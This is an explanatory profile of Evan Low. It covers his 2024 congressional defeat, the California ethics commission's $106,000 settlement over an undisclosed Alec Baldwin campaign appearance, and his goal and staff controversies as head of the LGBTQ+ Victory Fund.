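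The FEC has been unable to rule on anyone since the spring of 2025 because it lacks the four commissioners it needs to enforce the law (Garrett, 2025). Its chair, Shana Broussard, was still calling for new members in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026). *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved two nominees on December 1, 2026. The full Senate had not yet voted on them.

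### Why Low lost

Liccardo won by 50,690 votes. His side had argued all autumn that Low could not be trusted with campaign money and pointed out that the state's Fair Political Practices Commission was already investigating him. The Mercury News, the main San José daily, had urged readers to reject Low over the ads. These arguments are not evidence of why people voted against him. Larry Gerston, a political scientist at San José State, told San José Spotlight before the election that it is nearly impossible to know what moves voters, though he thought the hostility between the campaigns might put some of them off.

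The October dispute probably did not decide the race. Liccardo received 56 percent of the March votes cast for either him or Low, and 58 percent in November. Nearly 240,000 more people chose between the two men in November, and they split much as the March voters had. The dispute may have kept Low from gaining some votes, but he was well behind before it began.

Low's main problem was his small starting base. Five in six primary voters had picked somebody else. Although he was a sitting legislator, hardly any of the district's voters were still his constituents after redistricting, if Lemek's estimate is right. Liccardo had recently been mayor of the region's largest city, part of which was in the district.

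Low also had little to offer the 19 percent who had voted Republican in March and now had to choose between two Democrats or skip the race. His website promised to fight "MAGA extremism", and he had organised a letter in which 11 fellow legislators questioned whether Donald Trump could legally run for president. Liccardo, with his centrist endorsements, was probably the easier choice for many of these voters. Even if they had split evenly, Low would have needed to win over a large share of the Democrats and independents who had backed other candidates in March.

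## What has he done since leaving office?

On March 4, 2025, three months after Low left the Assembly, the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund and the Victory Institute named him their president and chief executive. He succeeded Annise Parker, a former mayor of Houston, who had led them since 2017. Parker had said in February 2024 that she would step down, according to the Washington Blade's *Evan Low named next LGBTQ+ Victory Fund president*.

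The Dallas activist William Waybourn and others founded the Fund in 1991 after seeing the success of EMILY's List, a political committee that elects Democratic women, according to Washington Blade (2026). The Institute trains candidates, supports LGBTQ+ officials in office, and publishes a yearly count of them. Low had once sat on its board.

When he took the job, he was facing formal charges from California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the state's campaign finance and ethics law.

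### The Alec Baldwin case

The case centred on the Foundation for California's Technology and Innovation Economy, a nonprofit that Low founded in 2017. It held events where people from the technology industry met state lawmakers away from the Capitol, according to CapRadio (2025). Low's Assembly chief of staff was the foundation's treasurer. A consultant to the Business and Professions Committee, which Low chaired, booked the foundation's entertainment and led its fundraising. Both also worked on behalf of his re-election campaign.

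In its 2025 report on the proposed penalty, CalMatters said the investigation began in 2020, on the day the outlet published an article about Low's ties to the foundation. The investigation initially concerned late paperwork. When a California official asks a donor to give to a charity, the gift counts as a "behested payment", and the official must report it within 30 days if it is $5,000 or more. The rule lets the public see who may be trying to win an official's favour.

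Low filed 16 of these reports late between 2018 and 2020, covering $227,500, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's settlement of the case, *Stipulation, Decision and Order* (2025). He reported a $35,000 gift from Apple to his foundation 527 days after the deadline. He filed that report in May 2020, after investigators had contacted him, on the same day as overdue reports for Facebook and AT&T. Other donors gave to Equality California or to the California Legislative LGBT Foundation, where Low was president. They included the California Dental Association, whose members hold the kind of state licence his committee dealt with.

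The settlement does not allege that any donor got something in return. The investigators found no evidence that Low meant to hide these gifts, and attributed the delays to negligence. Low blamed the pandemic for the delays in five of the reports, which were only five to eight days late.

The investigators then found a more serious problem. On February 7, 2020, the actor Alec Baldwin appeared at both the foundation's annual technology summit and a Lunar New Year party that Low's campaign held to raise money for his re-election. The foundation paid Baldwin's entire $220,000 fee and all of his travel costs, about $7,000.

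Emails quoted in the settlement show how the deal came about. In October 2019, the committee consultant offered Baldwin's agency a single fee for the two events. When a draft contract arrived in November, she asked whether the party could go in a separate contract that called it voluntary. The agency replied that it was not voluntary, and that Baldwin would get his full fee even if he skipped it. She asked again the next day, citing advice from the foundation's lawyers. Low's chief of staff eventually signed two contracts. Both covered both events, but one set the fee at $220,000 and the other listed it as "Voluntary Appearance".

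Baldwin split his time evenly between the events, so the commission treated half of the cost, $113,524.50, as a campaign expense. Low's campaign left the expense out of seven filings in a row, three of them due before the March 2020 primary. At the end of 2020 he closed the campaign committee, reported that it had no debts, and moved about $2.5 million to his next campaign account, which was more than enough to repay the foundation.

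Investigators first treated the money as a contribution from the foundation that exceeded the legal limit on donations to a candidate. A hearing officer found probable cause in November 2024, and Low received the formal accusation on January 21, 2025. Low then admitted that he had known about the spending and had not disclosed it on time. The final settlement treated the money as an unpaid debt to the foundation, so it did not include a charge of exceeding the contribution limit.

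It lists 23 violations:

| Violation | Counts | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports of behested payments | 3 | $6,000 |
| Failing to verify campaign filings | 7 | $35,000 |
| Leaving the debt out of campaign filings | 7 | $35,000 |
| Not itemising payments to the agency and other suppliers | 4 | $20,000 |
| Keeping no records of the spending | 1 | $5,000 |
| Closing the committee with a debt unpaid | 1 | $5,000 |
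| Total | 23 | $106,000 |

The case was narrower than its 23 counts suggest. Twenty of them come from the one party, and each filing that omitted the debt produced at least two. According to the settlement, the party was an isolated event. Still, each of those 20 counts carried the maximum fine of $5,000. Low was also an experienced candidate, and the commission had sent him a warning letter in 2013 for paying campaign expenses with personal money without first depositing it in the campaign's bank account.

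In the settlement, Low admits that he knew about the spending and failed to disclose it, while the commission's enforcement staff conclude that there was an intent to conceal. Low accepted the document as an accurate summary of the facts, but that summary includes his claim that he acted in good faith. The Advocate, citing a commission press release, went further than the settlement and reported that he had admitted to deliberately hiding the payment.

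Low's explanations are hard to reconcile. In an April 2023 interview, he told investigators that Baldwin had come to the party of his "own accord" and that he had not been involved in booking him. As evidence that he believed this at the time, he pointed to a Facebook post in which he had called the appearance voluntary. But he also maintained that the campaign had intended to repay the foundation for the appearance. If Baldwin had volunteered, there would have been little to repay. The campaign repaid the money only as a condition of the settlement, about five years later.

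The emails are strong evidence that someone working for Low wanted the party to look unpaid, but weaker evidence of what Low intended, because the consultant wrote them and attributed the idea to lawyers. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, an ethics watchdog, however, told reporters that the findings showed a "knowing and willing attempt to skirt the law", according to ABC7 News.

The proposed settlement became public in late March 2025, a few weeks after Low's appointment. Hase reported in The Mercury News that the commissioners still had to approve it at their April 10 meeting, and CapRadio reported the fine the next day. Low did not dispute the charges and agreed to pay.

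The commission had also looked at whether the foundation should have disclosed the donors behind travel it paid for, but it closed the matter without action. Brereton (2025), an enforcement official, told the foundation in *No Action Closure Letter* on March 3 that it had not reached the threshold for filing a list of those donors.

### The 9.3 percent goal

Low says he wants to use his role at the Victory Fund to raise the LGBTQ+ share of elected officials to 9.3 percent, matching the share of American adults who told Gallup they were LGBTQ+. He presented the goal as a response to hostile legislation. He said in the Victory Fund's announcement of his appointment that LGBTQ+ people were being "systematically legislated out of existence", and he told Metro Weekly that the best antidote was to have them present when officials make decisions.

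The LGBTQ+ Victory Institute's *Out for America 2026* (2026) counts 1,359 openly LGBTQ+ elected officials as of May 30, 2026, or 0.26 percent of about 520,000 elected positions. Reaching the goal of 9.3 percent would take another 46,972.

The gap is much smaller in prominent offices. Subtracting the Institute's shortfalls from its targets gives these figures:

| Office | LGBTQ+ officials now | Share of all seats | Number needed for 9.3 percent |
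|---|---|---|---|
| Governors | 3 | 5.5% | 5 |
| Mayors in the Institute's count | 70 | about 5.4% | 121 |
| State legislators | 245 | 3.2% | 704 |
| US House | 12 | 2.7% | 41 |
| US Senate | 1 | 1.0% | 9 |
| All elected offices | 1,359 | 0.26% | 48,331 |

Congress, the state legislatures and the governorships together are fewer than 500 officials short of Low's goal. Nearly all of the remaining gap is in local offices and the courts. The goal therefore depends mostly on offices like the city council seat Low first won in Campbell, and few of those races attract national attention or money.

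The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Gallup's respondents only had to tell a pollster how they identify, but officials count only if they are publicly out and the Institute knows about them. A member of a small-town board is easier to miss than a member of Congress. The Institute acknowledges that part of each year's growth in its count comes from officials coming out while in office, or from its finding people who were already in office.

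Even so, the count grew by only 2 percent between May 2025 and May 2026, roughly Low's first year. At that rate, reaching the target would take about 180 years. That one-year rate is a harsh test of a new leader, because most state and federal elections fall in even-numbered years. The count has roughly tripled since 2017, but even if it kept growing that fast, parity would be nearly 30 years away. The 9.3 percent goal is more useful as a measure of how underrepresented LGBTQ+ people are than as something Low can expect to achieve in the job.

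The goal is also in tension with the Fund's endorsement rules. Low told Metro Weekly that the mission covers "all LGBTQ+ people", including Republicans and independents. But the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund says it endorses only candidates who support LGBTQ+ equality and "the right to bodily autonomy", and it describes the officials it wants to elect as "pro-choice". Electing an openly gay Republican who opposes abortion would move the country closer to the 9.3 percent goal, but that candidate would not qualify for the Fund's endorsement. Democrats make up 74 percent of the officials in the Institute's count, although the number of Republicans grew faster over the past year.

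### The 2026 elections

The midterms were Low's first national elections in charge of the Victory Fund. Republicans had spent heavily on ads about transgender rights in 2024, and after Donald Trump won, some Democrats wondered whether the issue was costing them votes. Low rejected the idea that LGBTQ+ people were a political liability. He pointed to three LGBTQ+ members of Congress who had won that year: Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Representatives Sarah McBride of Delaware and Julie Johnson of Texas. Baldwin is his best example because Trump carried Wisconsin, while McBride and Johnson ran in safely Democratic territory.

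In an early 2026 interview with The Advocate, *LGBTQ+ Task Force’s Evan Low* (2026), Low advised candidates to be open about who they are and campaign on ordinary concerns such as health care and the cost of living. The headline places him at the wrong organisation. The American Civil Liberties Union had counted 366 anti-LGBTQ+ bills introduced by state lawmakers in the first 29 days of the year, and Low wanted the movement to do more than block them. The Fund was tracking more than 80 LGBTQ+ candidates for federal office. Nearly 60 people applied for the 15 places in the Institute's pilot training programme for transgender candidates.

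Fight for Our Rights, a political committee that works to defeat anti-LGBTQ+ lawmakers, offered some support for this approach in the same article. Its post-election research found that anti-transgender messages rarely decided how people voted, and that candidates did well when they answered the attacks briefly and returned to everyday issues. The committee has a stake in that conclusion. It also highlighted races its side had won, which makes it hard to tell how much the strategy contributed.

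Most of the Fund's work was in races further down the ballot. The Advocate (2026) reported that one batch of spring endorsements covered 35 candidates in 19 states, mainly in races for city councils, county commissions and state legislatures.

In November, Democrats regained control of Congress. The Fund said its endorsed candidates won 501 races, from governorships to city councils, according to The Advocate's *LGBTQ+ Victory Fund’s next chair backs embattled CEO Evan Low* (2026). The total does not show how many of them would have won without the Fund. Candidates must demonstrate a path to victory before they are endorsed, so many start with a reasonable chance. The total is also a poor measure of progress towards 9.3 percent, because re-elected incumbents do not add to the number of LGBTQ+ officials. Even if all 501 wins had added someone new, the share would have risen only from 0.26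 to 0.36 percent.

### The complaints from former employees

By the midterms, Low was also defending his record as a manager. In August 2026, former employees wrote to the board alleging that he had bullied staff and mismanaged the organisation's finances.

The board hired outside lawyers to investigate. Christian Ulvert, a Florida political consultant who was then on the board and is now its incoming chair, told The Advocate that the lawyers had independently reviewed every aspect of the complaints. He said the board voted unanimously in September to accept their report and then to close the matter.

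Lavers (2026) made the dispute public on October 1 in *Victory Fund board investigates former staffers’ allegations against CEO Evan Low*. The Fund said that the investigation had covered all the allegations and that "no legal or policy violations were substantiated". It said the board still had confidence in Low.

Two opinion pieces followed in the Washington Blade. On October 5, Waybourn (2026), one of the Fund's founders, called for new leadership in *Evan Low is not the leader the Victory Fund needs* and urged the board to act before the organisation lost its legacy. The next day, board leaders Falk, Pulchin and Katz (2026), in *The facts about Victory Fund’s investigation and the path forward*, objected to what they called an "inaccurate impression" of how the boards had handled the complaints. Joseph Falk and Howard Pulchin had chaired the two boards when they hired Low, so they were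 also defending their own choice.

The third author, Nancy Katz, was less reassuring. Politico obtained a recording of a staff meeting that October at which she described most of the former employees' claims as "true in the sense that they occurred". Low told Politico that he had cooperated with the investigation, that some of the claims were false, and that others took events out of context.

Katz's remark does not necessarily contradict the board's finding. A chief executive can treat people badly without breaking the law or a written policy, or spend money unwisely without misusing it. But the remark does undercut any suggestion that the investigation cleared Low of the conduct itself. Katz did not specify which allegations she meant or how serious they were. The board's unanimous vote shows that its members were willing to keep him, but not whether his former employees were right about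 how he treated them.

On December 4, Politico reported that more than 20 employees, including five department vice presidents, had left the Fund and the Institute since Low took over, as The Advocate recounted three days later. Some turnover is normal under a new leader, and the number alone does not show why people left or how many of them blamed Low. The loss of five vice presidents in 21 months is harder to dismiss as normal turnover, because a chief executive relies on people at that level to run the organisation.

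Ulvert had spoken to The Advocate the day before Politico's report appeared. He credited the staff with the November victories and called Low "a strong CEO who has earned the support of our board".
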